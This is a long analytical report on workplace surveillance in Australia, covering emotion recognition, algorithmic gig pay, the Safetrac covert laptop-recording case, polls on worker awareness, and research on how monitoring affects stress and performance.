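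There is less measured evidence than these warnings suggest. Farthing and colleagues describe one specific result, from a 2019 article by Lauren Rhue, in which a system assessed Black faces as angrier than white faces even when both were smiling. AI has changed enormously since then, so the result can't show how large the bias is in a product on sale in 2026. It does show that a commercial claim of objectivity needs testing separately for different groups before an employer relies on it. The more general objection, that a face is weak evidence of a feeling, applies to newer software too.

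Farthing and colleagues argue that analysing workers' faces throughout the day would be an unjustifiable intrusion on their privacy, even if the system were perfectly accurate. The Victorian government has proposed a ban on using biometrics to read workers' emotions.

### Pay set from workers' data

Monitoring can affect an employee's pay indirectly, when a productivity score counts towards a bonus or the next roster. For gig workers the effect can be immediate, because the platform sets a price for each job. Farthing and colleagues write that rideshare companies such as Uber have reportedly adopted opaque AI systems that use worker data to set pay for each ride, and that these systems push pay down to the lowest workers will accept.

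A platform records which offers each driver has accepted and refused. Two drivers, for example, might be near a passenger who will pay $30. One has usually refused trips that pay less than $20, while the other, who needs the money more, has often accepted $16. Software designed to pay as little as possible would offer the trip to the second driver for $16, and the platform would keep $4 more than if it had paid the first driver $20. More careful measurement would not answer the objection to this practice, because the records are already accurate and the objection is to how the platform uses them.

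Pay can change from trip to trip without being tailored to individual drivers, because a price based on distance, time and local demand would be the same for any driver who took the trip. The test for tailored pay is whether two drivers receive different offers for the same trip at the same moment, and why. The platform can find this out, but drivers can't easily do so because they see only their own offers.

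The allegation of personalised pay remains unproven in Australia. The works that Farthing and colleagues cite for it are American, chiefly a 2023 Columbia Law Review article by the legal scholar Veena Dubal, and they don't include Uber's reply. A platform could do much to answer the allegation by publishing which data its pay software uses and letting an independent auditor compare offers.

Platforms can also cut off a worker's income. IEU VicTas' *Workplace surveillance*, an article from an education union, quotes Susannah Copson of Big Brother Watch on a gig worker who received a settlement from Uber Eats after arguing that racially biased face checks had barred him from the app and so from working. The checks were meant to verify identity, not read emotions, and a settlement is not a finding that the software was biased. But a courier paid only by the delivery loses income from the moment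 a check wrongly rejects him until the platform corrects the mistake.

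## How monitoring goes unnoticed, and how many workers know

A worker can hardly dispute a score, a warning or a low pay offer if she doesn't know that anyone collected the data behind it. Sometimes the employer has hidden the monitoring. But an employer may also switch on a new function in a program workers already use, rely on a contract clause too broad to tell them much, or treat their silence about a new policy as agreement. A worker may also know about a camera but not know that her manager has started using it to assess her.

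### Concealed installation: Safetrac

Safetrac, the compliance training company that recorded staff at home through their laptops, had 70 employees in 2025. The Australian Financial Review investigated the case that August, and Media Dragon's blog post *Company turned laptops into covert recording devices to monitor WFH* (2025) reproduces the newspaper's story. Safetrac's chief executive, Deborah Coram, had complained since late 2024 that remote workers were underperforming. Safetrac says it told all staff at a meeting on 6 February that it would introduce "additional employee computer monitoring and surveillance".

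In mid-April Safetrac installed Teramind on company laptops. The software recorded the screens of selected employees, including their Teams meetings. By default it also recorded sound from their microphones from 8 am to 6 pm, and it could pick up voices within a few feet of the laptop. The licence covered up to ten people at a time, and staff had no way of knowing who they were. Several managers who had discussed surveillance at an April meeting told the newspaper they had assumed it meant keyboard or browser tracking. Two senior employees learned that it went further around 30 May, when Coram told them she had been "up all night" watching Teams meetings.

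Safetrac later wrote that it had turned off the audio and visual capture by 2 June. The recording therefore lasted about seven weeks, slightly less than the two months Farthing and colleagues give. Once staff knew about the recording, some put their laptops in the closet or went out to the street to use their phones, and one employee's children started whispering near the computer.

Safetrac's lawyers argued that employees had consented to surveillance when they signed their contracts, including surveillance under a company policy. When Safetrac installed the software, that policy was four sentences long and allowed devices that "may capture images and sound of employees in the course of their employment". Safetrac also claimed a legitimate business purpose, managing poor performance. It said that one employee's laptop had been idle for about half the day, and that the recorded conversations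 reinforced its view of the employee's limited productivity. The company said that only Coram had listened to the audio, and called its practices "entirely lawful, appropriate, and justified".

Startup Daily's *Company used laptops as ‘listening devices’* (2025) reports the company's position that workers had agreed to the extra monitoring earlier in the year. In the newspaper's more detailed account, Safetrac notified them at the February meeting, which is a weaker claim than agreement. People at that meeting said the announcement was brief and vague. The consent argument also can't cover family members, who had signed nothing.

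A careful reader of Safetrac's policy would therefore have known that sound recording was possible, but not that a microphone might run all day in her home. By the end of June Coram was rewriting the policy to name Teramind, explain what it monitored and limit the monitoring to between 9 am and 5 pm. Safetrac could have included those details just as easily in April. OHS Reps' *A TALE OF TWO COMPANIES AND SURVEILLANCE OVER-REACH*, an article on a union-run site, adds that the company altered the policy without formally consulting employees.

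Safetrac says the recording had stopped by 2 June. On 5 June, Coram presented a webinar on Australia's new right to sue over serious invasions of privacy, so ignorance of privacy law is an unlikely explanation.

In June, two employees complained through lawyers about the surveillance. Safetrac locked them out of its systems within days and dismissed them within weeks. It attributed one dismissal to underperformance and the other to a text message calling the company "the wild west" and threatening to go to the media. By late August, Victorian police were investigating whether anyone had committed an offence, and the two had also complained to the federal privacy regulator. Victoria's workers' compensation scheme had also accepted a claim that the surveillance led to a staff member's anxiety and depression.

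That compensation decision, the only official finding in the 2025 coverage, concerns the cause of an illness, not whether the recording was lawful. A claim that Safetrac had sacked someone for complaining was about to go to mediation at the Fair Work Commission, but even a ruling on it might not have settled whether the recording was legal. Farthing and colleagues retold the case in March 2026 without mentioning a ruling, a settlement or a criminal charge.

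It is hard to estimate how many other employers do this, because workers can't report monitoring they don't know about in a survey. Software for hidden monitoring has been on sale for years. Alsever (2021), in *Your company could be spying on you*, reported that some products let managers secretly turn on cameras and microphones and log keystrokes. In New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory, employers must give at least 14 days' notice of monitoring, with specific details (Swinburne University, *Does your employer have to tell if they’re spying on you through*, 2023), so an employer there who hides such software is usually breaking the law.

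### New functions in familiar software

An update to existing software can also add monitoring, leaving no new program for a worker to notice. The location function in Microsoft Teams, a program for chat and video meetings, is one example. Office Wi-Fi transmitters are in fixed places, so software that knows which building each one serves can infer where a laptop is without GPS. Colleagues can use the location to find one another, and a manager can use it to check who came in. A location that fails to update may suggest that somebody stayed at home.

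Farthing and colleagues describe the location tool as opt-in but don't specify who opts in, which is the most important detail for whether workers know about it. If the employer's IT department can switch the tool on for everyone, it is opt-in only for the employer, and a worker might see no more than a changed line beside her name. If each worker has to accept a prompt, she learns about the tool then, although she would have little choice if her manager told her to accept. A product could also require both steps. She would still need to know who can see her location and whether the system keeps a history of it.

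The Teams function is therefore a good example of how monitoring could go unnoticed, but weak evidence that Australian employers are secretly tracking anyone. Farthing and colleagues add that Teams offers usage analytics and draws on data from other Microsoft products. A worker who thinks of Teams as a messaging tool might not expect either.

Phone apps cause a similar misunderstanding. Northeastern University researchers tested nine workplace monitoring platforms and found that three could collect a worker's location at any time, even with the app in the background. A worker who opens an app to clock in could reasonably assume that it collects data only while it is open. Three of the nine could also require motion-sensor data from the phone before letting the worker clock in. Nine platforms are too few to estimate how many workers this affects, and the study doesn't measure their use in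 Australia.

The data may also go to companies the worker has never heard of. Bussewitz reports on an investigation by three American universities, which found that some of the most common monitoring programs had shared workers' names, email addresses and other details with hundreds of data brokers and technology companies. The programs' makers had not clearly disclosed this, so an employer who explained one of these programs honestly to staff might have left out the sharing because he didn't know about it.

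### Broad clauses and silence

Many workers have in some sense received notice of monitoring. A clause stating that a company "may monitor the use of its systems", for example, would cover both a filter that blocks gambling websites and a program that takes a screenshot of every computer once a minute. A worker who reads it learns that monitoring is possible, but not which tools the employer has bought, when they run, who sees the results or how a bad result could harm her.

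An employer who later wants to extend the monitoring may email staff a new policy and treat the lack of any specific objection as consent. If five of 200 employees object, the employer may count the other 195 as having agreed, whether they approved, never opened the attachment, didn't understand it or were afraid to complain.

Workers can misunderstand monitoring even when the policy is clear. AHRI's *6 common questions about employee monitoring*, a guide for human resources managers, quotes an adviser who has seen employers use staff's messages as evidence against them. The staff had sent the messages on work systems but thought they were private. In such a case, the employer may have disclosed the monitoring properly, but the worker may not have connected a general rule about company systems with a joke to a colleague.

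Talbot Mills, the firm behind the Minderoo poll, explored consent in focus groups in June 2026. Talbot Mills Research's *Data Privacy, Data Centres and Copyright* (2026) reports that participants were generally comfortable with AI as a tool for their own work, but much less comfortable with monitoring. Many argued that people who agree to monitoring to keep a job haven't chosen freely. Some noted that language barriers and insecure work put recent migrants, among others, in a weaker position. Participants broadly agreed that some practices, such as audio recording in the home and always-on viewing of screens, should be off-limits even with formal consent. Safetrac had recorded both sound and screens in employees' homes, and had defended itself by citing consent. Focus groups can show how people reason, but they are too small to show how many Australians agree.

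### Known data, unknown uses

In cases of purpose creep, the worker knows about the device or the record but not about its new use. When an employer starts using safety cameras to assess staff, nothing visible changes. In its submission to the state inquiry, the Victorian Trades Hall Council (2024) complained of employers using "opaquely collected surveillance data" to justify action against workers. In such cases, a worker may first learn what the system recorded when a manager presents it at a disciplinary meeting.

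The new use can also be commercial. The Australia Today's *Every click is monitored* recounts the Finance Sector Union's example of Kathryn Sullivan, a former Commonwealth Bank employee who unknowingly helped train a chatbot that the bank later used to cut her job. This is the union's account of a contested kind of change, and it concerns her work more than surveillance in the ordinary sense. But it shows how someone can be fully aware of a task without knowing what the employer will do with the results.

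Predictions like those *Slippery Slope* describes are even harder to notice, because a worker may know about every camera and log without knowing that software combines her records into a prediction for her employer.

Deleting old records limits purpose creep, because an employer can't put records it no longer has to new uses. *Practical tips for modern workplace surveillance*, advice to employers from the law firm Mallesons, recommends consistent retention periods for footage, with longer storage only for a legitimate business reason. But deletion can also harm workers by destroying evidence of what the employer did. Safetrac understood that its Teramind recordings were on an automatic deletion cycle, and by July it was still asking whether Teramind had kept any. Mallesons advises employers to switch off automatic deletion when they receive a legal request for recordings.

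### What the Talbot Mills poll measured

The Victorian inquiry found that employers monitor workers "often without knowledge or consent", according to a summary by the research centre ADM+S. The inquiry's examples included infrared cameras that scanned truck drivers in their cabins for 12 hours at a time, and phone apps that tracked the location of bank staff. The closest figure to a measure of how often this happens comes from a 2026 poll that Talbot Mills conducted for the Minderoo Foundation. Of more than 2,000 Australians surveyed, 43 percent were aware that some employers use technology, including AI, to monitor workers, and 9 percent knew that it happened in their own workplace.

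Farthing and colleagues cite the poll as forthcoming and don't print its questions. The wording could change the result a great deal. Someone who swipes a card to enter the office might answer no to a question about "monitoring technology" but yes to one that listed access cards. The word "AI" might also make people think of something more unusual than a camera over the till.

It also isn't clear whether the 9 percent is a share of workers or of all adults. Farthing and colleagues refer to "Australians surveyed" for the awareness figures but to "surveyed workers" for most of the figures on attitudes. If the awareness figures cover all adults, they include retired people and others with no employer to monitor them.

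If the 9 percent refers to all adults, the share of workers who know of monitoring in their workplace could be higher, and another Talbot Mills survey allows a rough estimate. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports on an online survey of 2,010 adults in January 2026, of whom 1,336 were in paid work. This may be the same survey as the Minderoo poll, since the polling firm, year and approximate sample size match, but the published results contain no questions about monitoring at work. If they are the same, 9 percent of all adults is about 181 people. Assuming all of them had jobs, they would make up 13.5 percent of the respondents in paid work, which is one and a half times the headline figure but still a small minority.

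For a simple random sample of 2,010 people, a result of 9 percent has a margin of sampling error of about 1.3 percentage points either way. The uncertainty about who answered and how they understood the question is several times larger.

Low awareness in a poll is also poor evidence of concealment. In the January survey, only 9 percent of adults had heard of the AI Safety Institute or the National AI Plan, although the federal government had announced both. Workers may likewise miss monitoring that their employer disclosed in an IT policy, which probably gets less attention than a national announcement.

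The poll's findings on attitudes are more detailed. Respondents distinguished between purposes, and between tools.

| Purpose of monitoring | Find it acceptable | Monitoring tool or use | Concerned about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting company property | 69% | Audio surveillance | 72% |
| Health and safety | 68% | Live-screen monitoring | 71% |
| Training | 65% | Location tracking | 71% |
| Tracking productivity | 44% | Emotion recognition | 70% |
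| Managing behaviour | 39% | Automating timesheets | 48% |

If the same people answered both questions in the table, at least 39 percent accept monitoring for safety and are also concerned about location tracking, because 68 and 71 add up to 139, which is 39 more than 100. These views are compatible, since a miner may want the control room to know where he is underground but object if it uses the same signal to time his lunch break.

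When respondents were asked to choose between two statements, 52 percent said that monitoring workers with technology is a fundamental breach of trust and privacy, and 38 percent said that employers are within their rights to monitor performance. Seventy-five percent agreed that employers should monitor only if they communicate it clearly and it is strictly necessary to check that people are meeting their job requirements. That statement combines two conditions, so it can't show whether people care more about being told or about necessity. Few respondents knew of monitoring at their own workplace, so most were probably judging practices they had not knowingly experienced.

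### Why 9 percent doesn't mean that 91 percent are watched secretly

The other 91 percent in the poll includes everyone whose employer doesn't monitor at all, so the poll doesn't show how many workers are monitored without knowing it. Working that out would also require the total number of workers whose employers monitor them.

Call that share *m*. If 9 percent of all workers are monitored and know it, then *m* − 0.09 are monitored and don't know it. Dividing by *m* gives the unaware share of monitored workers:

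(*m* − 0.09) / *m*

If employers monitor 20 percent of workers and 9 percent of workers know they are monitored, the other 11 percent don't know, which is 55 percent of those monitored. If employers monitor 59 percent, a figure borrowed from a 2020 survey of business leaders, the share who don't know rises to 85 percent. The last column of this table repeats the calculation with 13.5 percent in place of 9, in case the poll's figure was a percentage of all adults.

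| Workers monitored (*m*) | Monitored and unaware, as a share of all workers | Unaware share of monitored workers | The same share if 13.5% know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 55% | 32% |
| 30% | 21% | 70% | 55% |
| 59% | 50% | 85% | 77% |
| 100% | 91% | 91% | 86% |

Ninety-one percent of Australian workers would be monitored without knowing it only if employers monitored every worker. If employers monitored just 9 percent, every monitored worker would know, and there would be no awareness gap. The poll is compatible with either case, so choosing between them requires outside evidence about *m*, the share of workers who are monitored.

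The formula assumes that both figures describe the same group of people and count the same things as monitoring. If *m* includes door passes but poll respondents thought only of spyware, the formula will count workers who know about their door passes as unaware.

The calculation also assumes that everyone who reports monitoring is right about it. Some people may suspect a system that doesn't exist, or work for a company that monitors a different department. If such mistakes accounted for 2 of the 9 percentage points, the unaware share at *m* = 20 percent would rise from 55 to 65 percent.

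The formula also treats awareness as all or nothing. A bank employee who knows that the bank records her calls, but not that software also scores her tone, counts as aware. The published result doesn't show how much the 9 percent knew, so the figure can't be used to test the institute's claim about the "true extent" of surveillance.

The calculation also does not separate hidden monitoring from monitoring that the employer disclosed on page 14 of a handbook, so even the 85 percent includes both workers who missed a notice and workers who never got one.

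### What employers and unions have reported

The best-known figures for the share of employers that monitor workers are several years old. In 2020 Capterra, a website that lists business software, surveyed 1,400 Australian professionals and found that 59 percent of the business leaders among them used software to monitor employees. The law firm survey with the 91 percent figure for location monitoring dates from 2021. Since then, some employers may have dropped the software when staff returned to the office, and others may have bought more.

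A share of employers is also different from a share of workers. If nine employers with 10 workers each monitor their staff and a tenth with 910 workers doesn't, then 90 percent of employers monitor, but they employ only 9 percent of the workers. That example is extreme, and large companies may well monitor more than small ones, which would push the figures the other way. An employer may also monitor only some of its staff. Safetrac would count as a monitoring employer in such a survey, though its licence covered at most 10 of its 70 employees at a time. Using 59 percent for *m* therefore illustrates the formula but doesn't estimate the Australian awareness gap.

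Union surveys ask workers directly and get much higher figures than the Minderoo poll.

| Survey | Who answered | Result | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capterra, 2020 | Business leaders among 1,400 professionals | 59% used monitoring software | Small and medium businesses; run by a site that lists such software |
| Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2021 | Australian employers | 91% monitored remote workers' locations with software | Pandemic conditions; counts employers, not staff |
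| Victorian Trades Hall Council, 2024 | Its members in Victoria | 61% aware of surveillance at work | Union members; people with a complaint are likelier to respond |
| National Tertiary Education Union, 2024 | 455 members in Victoria | 53% reported surveillance | The same, in one computer-heavy sector |
| Finance Sector Union, 2025 | Over 1,000 finance workers | 50% reported high or very high levels | One closely supervised industry; "high" is a matter of opinion |
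| Talbot Mills for Minderoo, 2026 | Over 2,000 Australians | 9% knew of monitoring in their workplace | May include people without jobs; wording unpublished |

The union results don't refute the 9 percent figure, because unions are strong in some industries and nearly absent from others. Union members could be more closely monitored than other workers, and also better informed if their union has told them what to look for. But the gap between 9 percent and 50 or 60 percent is too wide to attribute to the choice of respondents alone without better evidence, and at least some of it probably comes from differences in the questions.

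In the Victorian Trades Hall survey, 81 percent said that nobody had discussed the surveillance with them, and only 1 percent had a chance to opt out. Farthing and colleagues don't make clear whether the 81 percent is a share of all respondents or of those who knew about surveillance. Even if it is a share of all respondents and includes all of the 39 percent who were unaware, at least 42 percent of respondents knew about surveillance that nobody had discussed with them. That is about two-thirds of the 61 percent who knew. Many workers evidently learn about monitoring from a colleague, a visible camera, a union, or a notice that nobody talks them through.

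### Newer figures

More recent surveys exist, but none fully replaces the old ones. *HR's role in addressing concerns over AI surveillance in the workplace* (Tse, 2025) cites a finding by a women's employment service and a law firm that 60 percent of employers used technology to monitor employees in 2022. This is close to Capterra's result and has the same limitation, since it counts employers.

In the later Herbert Smith Freehills survey, 52 percent of employers used automated tools to monitor remote staff and 58 percent used them to monitor office staff. The figure for remote staff is well below the 91 percent from 2021, more likely because the firm asked a different question than because remote monitoring fell steeply. An employer can check the location of a remote login without thinking of that as using an automated monitoring tool. The Nightly changed "automated tools" to "AI" when it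 reported on the survey, and gave the total as almost half of workplaces in its headline but more than half in its first sentence.

The newest figure from workers comes from a 2026 poll that unions in New South Wales released, conducted by RedBridge, another research firm. HRD's *‘Threat has already arrived’* reports that 29 percent of workers in the state felt that AI or automated systems led to intrusive monitoring of them. A union statement on Medianet (2026) presents the poll alongside cases that unions had collected, including one in which factory managers used remote cameras to check workers' bathroom breaks and which newspapers they were holding.

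This result is difficult to reconcile with the Minderoo poll. New South Wales has a little under a third of Australia's people. If 29 percent of its workers know they are monitored, they alone make up about 9 percent of workers nationally, which would leave almost nobody aware in the rest of the country. The union surveys from Victoria make that very unlikely. Workers in New South Wales have a legal right to notice, which may raise awareness there, but differences between the polls' questions probably explain more of the discrepancy. One poll asked about an unpleasant experience that people could recognise from daily life, and the other apparently asked whether they knew of a technology. Some of the 29 percent may also have inferred, rightly or wrongly, that software was behind a demanding target.

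The size of the awareness gap depends heavily on which poll is used. With *m* at 59 percent, the unaware share of monitored workers is 85 percent if 9 percent of all workers know they are monitored, but 51 percent if 29 percent do. A better survey would ask employers which tools they use and on whom, then show the same list to a random sample of their staff. It would also record what each employer had told staff, so researchers could count workers who received no notice separately from those who received one and missed it.

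## What monitoring does to workers and to output

Workers accept many of the reasons employers give for monitoring them, such as safety and protecting company property. It is less clear whether monitoring achieves what employers want and how it affects the workers being monitored.

### The employers' case

Some monitoring is close to a duty. A bank needs a record of who opened a customer's file, both to identify a thief and to clear colleagues who weren't involved. A company that sends a technician to a remote site alone should be able to tell if she stops moving. An employer of truck drivers needs records to show a regulator whether they took their rest breaks.

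*How Data-Rich Workplaces Can Improve Worker Safety, Health, and Experience* (Clemens, 2025) argues that monitoring can make work safer. It was written for the Center for Data Innovation, a US think tank that wants employers to adopt workplace technology faster. Sensors in clothing or machinery can warn a worker whose sleeve is too close to a rotating belt, or slow the belt down. Wearable sensors can detect risky movements before they cause a back injury. Between January 2015 and December 2023, the US safety regulator recorded 18,312 injuries involving machinery, about a fifth of the severe injuries it tracked, and that share hardly changed. Clemens concludes that existing methods won't solve the problem. The figures don't show how many of these injuries sensors would have prevented.

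Clemens also objects to calling every device that collects data "surveillance", and would judge a tool by its purpose, transparency and context. A camera that secures a building is different from one that records what employees eat for lunch. The Human Technology Institute makes a similar distinction, but Clemens worries more that broad rules would keep useful tools out of workplaces. Clemens accepts that an employer could misuse safety data. Limiting who receives the data can reduce that risk, since a belt sensor protects a worker just as well if it alerts only her and the machine. A record of near misses could help the employer find a dangerous machine, but the record rarely needs to include workers' names.

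The case for monitoring remote workers is partly economic. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, explain it through agency theory, which deals with people who hire others to act for them. An employer can't specify every detail of a job, and the worker knows better than the employer how hard she is working. She could therefore do less without risking her salary, and monitoring reduces that advantage by giving the employer more information about her work.

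Monitoring can also benefit honest workers. A manager who rarely sees remote staff may favour the people in the office, and a record of finished work would help protect productive remote workers from being overlooked. This is a good argument for recording output, but a much weaker one for taking screenshots, which show only what was on a screen at one moment.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, found support for the safety claims. Its report *Digital Surveillance*, published in September 2025, is based on a review of 122 studies and interviews with people from 11 organisations, including two trade associations. Of the 36 studies that examined physical health and safety, 13 found that digital tools can alert workers to dangers or health problems, and 13 found that the tools can reduce injuries. Four found an increased risk of injury,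 and three found greater fatigue.

These counts don't measure how large the effects are. In one of the studies, sensors in a steering wheel could identify heart problems and sleepiness in drivers, but that doesn't show that the drivers had fewer crashes. The benefits came mostly from tools that employers used for safety, and the injuries mostly from tools that pushed people to work faster. Trade association representatives told GAO that employers may get poor results if they measure productivity with tools designed for safety and security.

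### Stress, satisfaction and performance in the older research

Researchers have studied electronic monitoring since the 1980s. The most useful summaries are meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. They usually report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two things go together, where 0 means no relationship.

Siegel and colleagues pooled 70 samples of people from 63 studies. They also compared laboratory studies with field studies of real workplaces.

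| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring, all studies | Laboratory | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.13 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 0.09 | too few studies | too few studies |

Counterproductive behaviour means deliberately breaking an organisation's rules or working against its aims, for example by wasting its resources.

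A correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress is small. If an employer monitored half its workers, about 54 percent of the monitored workers would have above-average stress, compared with 46 percent of the others. The result for performance is worse news for employers, because improving performance is a main reason for monitoring. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.06 to 0.03, so a worthwhile average gain is unlikely. Monitoring could still improve performance in some workplaces and harm it in others.

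The correlation between monitoring and stress is weaker evidence that monitoring causes stress than it looks. Almost all the laboratory studies were experiments, in which researchers decided who was monitored, and together they found no effect on stress. Almost all the field studies compared existing groups or surveyed workers about their jobs, and many took place in call centres. Call centre work could be stressful even without monitoring, so the job itself might explain part of the correlation.

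Siegel and colleagues think it more likely that laboratory studies underestimate the effect. In one, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, which is very different from having a job depend on a daily score. The objection is fair, but the field correlations still don't prove causation.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) pooled 73 samples with 17,512 people. It found a higher correlation between monitoring and stress, 0.19. The correlation didn't differ significantly with the purpose of the monitoring or what was recorded, though none of the stress studies concerned monitoring for training. This early version also found a small gain in task performance, but the journal version, *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (2023), did not. The two research teams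 searched much the same literature, so their agreement on stress is not independent confirmation.

Most of this research also predates current AI. Half the studies that Siegel and colleagues used date from 2009 or earlier. Siegel and colleagues left out research on electronic monitoring of hand-washing in hospitals because it concerns a single, well-defined behaviour. Clemens' main example is a hospital where a system reminds staff to wash their hands between patients, so the average result for performance isn't evidence against that example.

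### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Kala and Lyons (2025), in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, ran an experiment with freelancers on an online labour market. They sorted the freelancers by productivity, then randomly varied whether monitoring continued and whether they justified that decision by the person's performance. Because the groups were random, later differences between them are good evidence of cause. On average, monitoring had no significant effect on output, but failing to explain the decision reduced output.

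The university article *Digital Monitoring is No Substitute for Engaged Management for Remote Work Success* reports that the 434 participants worked through the platform Upwork and started under monitoring software. Less productive workers who had to keep the software on and were given no explanation produced about 17 percent less than those who could turn it off. More productive workers who could turn it off and were given no explanation produced 17 percent less than those who were still monitored.

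Each comparison varies both the monitoring and the explanation. But output fell both when monitoring continued without a reason and when it stopped without one, so the missing explanation is the more likely cause. The productive workers wanted more pay and didn't regard freedom from monitoring as a reward.

Extra monitoring improved work at a Chinese maker of electric cars. In *Money or Monitoring* (2025), Cai, Luo and Wang studied new hires on the production line, where each work station already received about 11 inspection visits a week. They randomly chose some of 79 stations for additional visits by an independent team. Workers at those stations received higher ratings from their managers and more performance bonuses, but they didn't work longer hours and were significantly more likely to quit.

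Replacing the workers who left cost so much that the extra monitoring lost the company money. The people who quit because of monitoring were not noticeably worse workers, so the company didn't benefit from their leaving. A signing bonus, which the researchers tested separately, reduced resignations and saved more than it cost.

If monitoring raises the output of 100 workers by 1 percent, the employer gains one worker's annual output. If replacing a worker loses four months' output, three extra resignations a year cancel that gain, before the employer has paid for any software. But the car maker used human inspectors, and workers may react differently to software they rarely notice.

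*Is This Really Kneaded?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of removing monitoring. A large German bakery chain asked its staff which in-store checklists took the most time for the least value, then removed two of them from a randomly chosen half of its stores. Sales rose and far fewer store managers left, with no measurable increase in workplace problems. The result doesn't show that all monitoring is harmful, because the chain chose checklists that staff already considered wasteful, and because checklists take up staff time in a way that cameras don't.

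The clearest evidence that digital monitoring can increase effort comes from two field experiments with taxi drivers in Senegal. In *Asymmetric Information and Digital Technology Adoption*, Houeix (2026) tested a technology that could show drivers' transactions to taxi owners. When owners could see the transactions, drivers worked harder, but fewer adopted the technology, and poorer and less productive drivers were especially reluctant. Hiding the transactions from owners nearly doubled adoption. Most Australian employees can't decline a tool like this, so their employers may learn of an objection only when someone resigns.

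None of these four experiments took place in Australia or tested AI that scores workers.

### Why monitoring can backfire

One explanation is lost autonomy. According to an established theory of job stress, high demands do the most harm when workers have little control over how to meet them. A monitoring system with a fixed target can both raise demands and reduce control. Siegel and colleagues found some support for this in the correlation between monitoring and job satisfaction, which was −0.25 in studies with performance targets and −0.08 in studies without them.

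Feedback made a larger difference. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 where the system gave workers feedback, and −0.02 where it didn't. This may surprise managers, who usually hear that feedback is good for staff. An automatic alert every time someone slows down may be too much feedback, or the wrong kind. However, these figures compare different studies, and the studies with feedback may also have differed in other ways.

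Monitoring can also make people work faster and rest less. A researcher told GAO that delivery software can set times that don't account for traffic or the driver's physical condition, so drivers take risks to keep up. Farthing and colleagues add that skipped breaks and an unsustainable pace can lead to repetitive strain injuries, and that transport workers under such pressure may endanger other people on the road. Even workers who don't mind the monitoring can get hurt, for example if they skip breaks to earn a bonus.

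Another explanation is that workers may see monitoring as a sign that their employer doesn't trust them, and respond by making less effort or breaking rules. According to Farthing and colleagues, research has shown that excessive surveillance increases rule-breaking. The pooled correlation of 0.09 is in the same direction, but it is small and comes from 11 samples, only one of them from a laboratory. Rule-breaking could also lead to monitoring, since an employer with a theft problem has more reason to install cameras.

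A worker may also try to look busy. If software counts emails, she can send three short ones where one would do. Researchers told GAO that many tools miss time spent reading, thinking or helping a colleague, so a worker monitored by such a tool has reason to do less of them. Recorded activity might then rise while the quality of the work falls. Farthing and colleagues recommend setting clear expectations and judging people by results instead, which is easier in jobs that produce something a manager can inspect.

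### Purpose, intrusiveness and openness

Workers seem to react better when they know why an employer monitors them and think the reason is fair. In the 2020 analysis by Ravid and colleagues, monitoring to judge performance or prevent losses had a correlation of −0.20 with workers' attitudes. The correlation for safety and administrative monitoring was 0.05, from only three samples. Monitoring with no stated reason had the most negative correlation, −0.27, but this came from so few samples that it could be due to chance. Siegel and colleagues also compared purposes and found the differences too uncertain to interpret.

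The evidence on intrusiveness is somewhat better. Ravid and colleagues counted monitoring as more invasive if it covered more of a worker's activities, singled out individuals or gave workers less control over it. Workers had worse attitudes where monitoring was more invasive (−0.17) and better attitudes where they had more control over it (0.24).

The effect of intrusiveness on output is less certain. More invasive monitoring was associated with worse performance (a correlation of −0.22 across six samples). Yet monitoring aimed at the person, such as video or location tracking, was associated with better task performance than monitoring aimed at the task, such as typing speed. Few studies covered tools that target thoughts, feelings or bodily signals, so employers who buy emotion recognition have little independent evidence that it improves work. Farthing and colleagues cite research indicating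 that such monitoring provokes stress.

Employers' openness about monitoring had a correlation of 0.24 with workers' attitudes across 13 samples. Workers who knew more about the monitoring were also more satisfied and felt better supported. Openness may not have been the cause in every study, because employers who explain their monitoring may also treat people better.

### Secret and disclosed monitoring

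Almost no studies could settle whether secret monitoring is worse than disclosed monitoring. Ravid and colleagues found only two studies that compared degrees of openness and measured task performance, and two that measured stress, which they considered too few to analyse. Most research on openness also compares workers who know more about the monitoring with workers who know less, because workers who don't know they are being monitored can't tell researchers how they feel about it.

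A hidden microphone can harm a worker who doesn't know about it, because it invades her privacy and her employer can use the recording to discipline her. It can make her anxious only if she finds out. Safetrac's staff had no reason to change their behaviour until they learned about the recordings. The accepted compensation claim for anxiety and depression came after that.

Secret monitoring can't deter anyone, because people change their behaviour only if they think someone might be watching. *Conspicuous Monitoring and Remote Work* (Jensen, Lyons and colleagues, 2020) reports a field experiment in Kenya that made the activity of the people monitoring remote workers more visible, without changing the pay or the technology. The workers then did better on parts of the task for which they received no direct payment. Even employers who care only about output therefore have a reason to be open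 about monitoring.

Secrecy makes more sense when an employer wants to catch someone it already suspects. A retailer that announces a hidden camera in the stockroom will probably not catch the thief. But this argument supports secret monitoring only for a particular suspicion and a limited time, not for recording ordinary work in the hope of finding something.

A vague notice about monitoring can also increase workers' stress. A worker who knows that her laptop might be recording, but not when, has to behave as if it always is. According to GAO, six studies found that a lack of transparency about digital surveillance harms workers' mental health. People GAO interviewed mentioned uncertainty about what data employers collect, how they use it and who can see it. A useful notice would cover those points, and the Upwork experiment suggests that it should also explain why the employer is monitoring.

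### What Australian workers and unions describe

The most serious new testimony in *Drawing the Line* concerns a warehouse distribution centre. The Australian Workers' Union said a productivity monitoring tool there was affecting workers' mental health "in really serious ways", and Information Age reports that some workers had panic attacks before going in. The union described workers who felt resentful, and often ashamed, that someone or something was checking on them from second to second.

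The young worker who quit after having to stay on Zoom all day was monitored through an ordinary video call, with no score and apparently no AI. The Victorian Trades Hall Council said she found it extremely intimidating. Her case shows that a manager can monitor someone oppressively with software that nearly every office already has.

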